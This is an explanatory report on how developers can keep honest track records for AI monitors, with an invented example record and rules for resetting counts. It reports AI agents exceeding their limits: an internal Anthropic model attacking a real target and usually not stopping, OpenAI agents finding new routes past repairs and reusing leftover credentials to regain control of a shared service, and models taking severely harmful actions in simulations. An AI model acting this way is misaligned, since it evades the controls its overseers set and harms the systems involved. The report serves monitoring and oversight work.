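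The developer should also explain how it would find a miss. The July search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked the set containing the January incident. A record should give the date and method of the last search, the share of approvals that people have read, and any periods without logs. Without this information, a customer cannot estimate how many misses remain undiscovered. Even with it, the most recent months should count for less, because two of the six cases took seven months or more to be discovered.

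First accounts of an incident can be wrong, so the developer should keep the full transcripts. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about one replay in twenty, so recording that it "stopped by itself" would have been accurate but misleading. The company also withdrew its confident claims about what its models had believed, because it had based them on what the models wrote.

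The table shows what a usable record might contain for the developer's own older model after a trial as a monitor. The entries are invented.

| What the record states | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Release of 3 February, with the instructions of 10 March |
| Tasks | Reviewing a coding agent's commands, but not its emails or payments |
| Volume | 1,000,000 reviews from 10 March to 30 September, with nine days of logs missing |
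| Real challenges | 60 harmful commands found in real work and 400 planted ones |
| How misses would be found | Two people read 3,000 random approvals, and staff searched all logs on 15 September |
| Changes since | A more capable agent replaced the old one on 1 August |

The record covers a million reviews, but only those since 1 August concern the current agent. The developer would need to know how many of the 460 harmful commands date from that period and how many of those the monitor caught.

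A record in this form also makes it easier to compare companies fairly. A company that searches its transcripts and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that does neither, and the second company's model should not gain an advantage from that lack of disclosure.

### When to reset a record

Under the rule of three, a developer has to restart its count of successful reviews after any change to the monitor or the agent it watches, and after any repair to the systems around them. OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming.

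Conditions can also change without the developer's knowledge. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found credentials and code left by earlier agents, and used them to regain control of the shared software service. The new agents started from a more dangerous position than the earlier ones, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to change the test in that way. A developer that discovers such a change has reason to restart the count from the date the conditions changed, rather than the date somebody noticed.

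If the developer learns that a monitor or its logs were switched off for a time, it should remove that period from the record. The rest may still be valid. The developer should also look for similar gaps, because when Anthropic found that its filters were missing, it concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

Some earlier results remain useful after a reset, because a developer can run the new version of the monitor on stored transcripts and compare its verdicts with the old version's. This works better for monitors than for agents. When Anthropic replayed its incidents with newer models, each model had to continue from another model's actions, so the replays may not show how it would have behaved on its own. A monitor's normal job is to read another model's actions, so stored transcripts test it realistically, although the developer should reserve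 some for testing and not use them to improve the monitor.

Old failures should stay in the record after a reset. Otherwise a developer could fix a monitor after each serious miss and present it as a new system without incidents. A fix may also be incomplete. In the simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still did so in about three runs in ten. The developer should therefore test each new version on the cases its predecessors missed, and mark a failure as resolved only when the new version handles fresh cases of the same kind.
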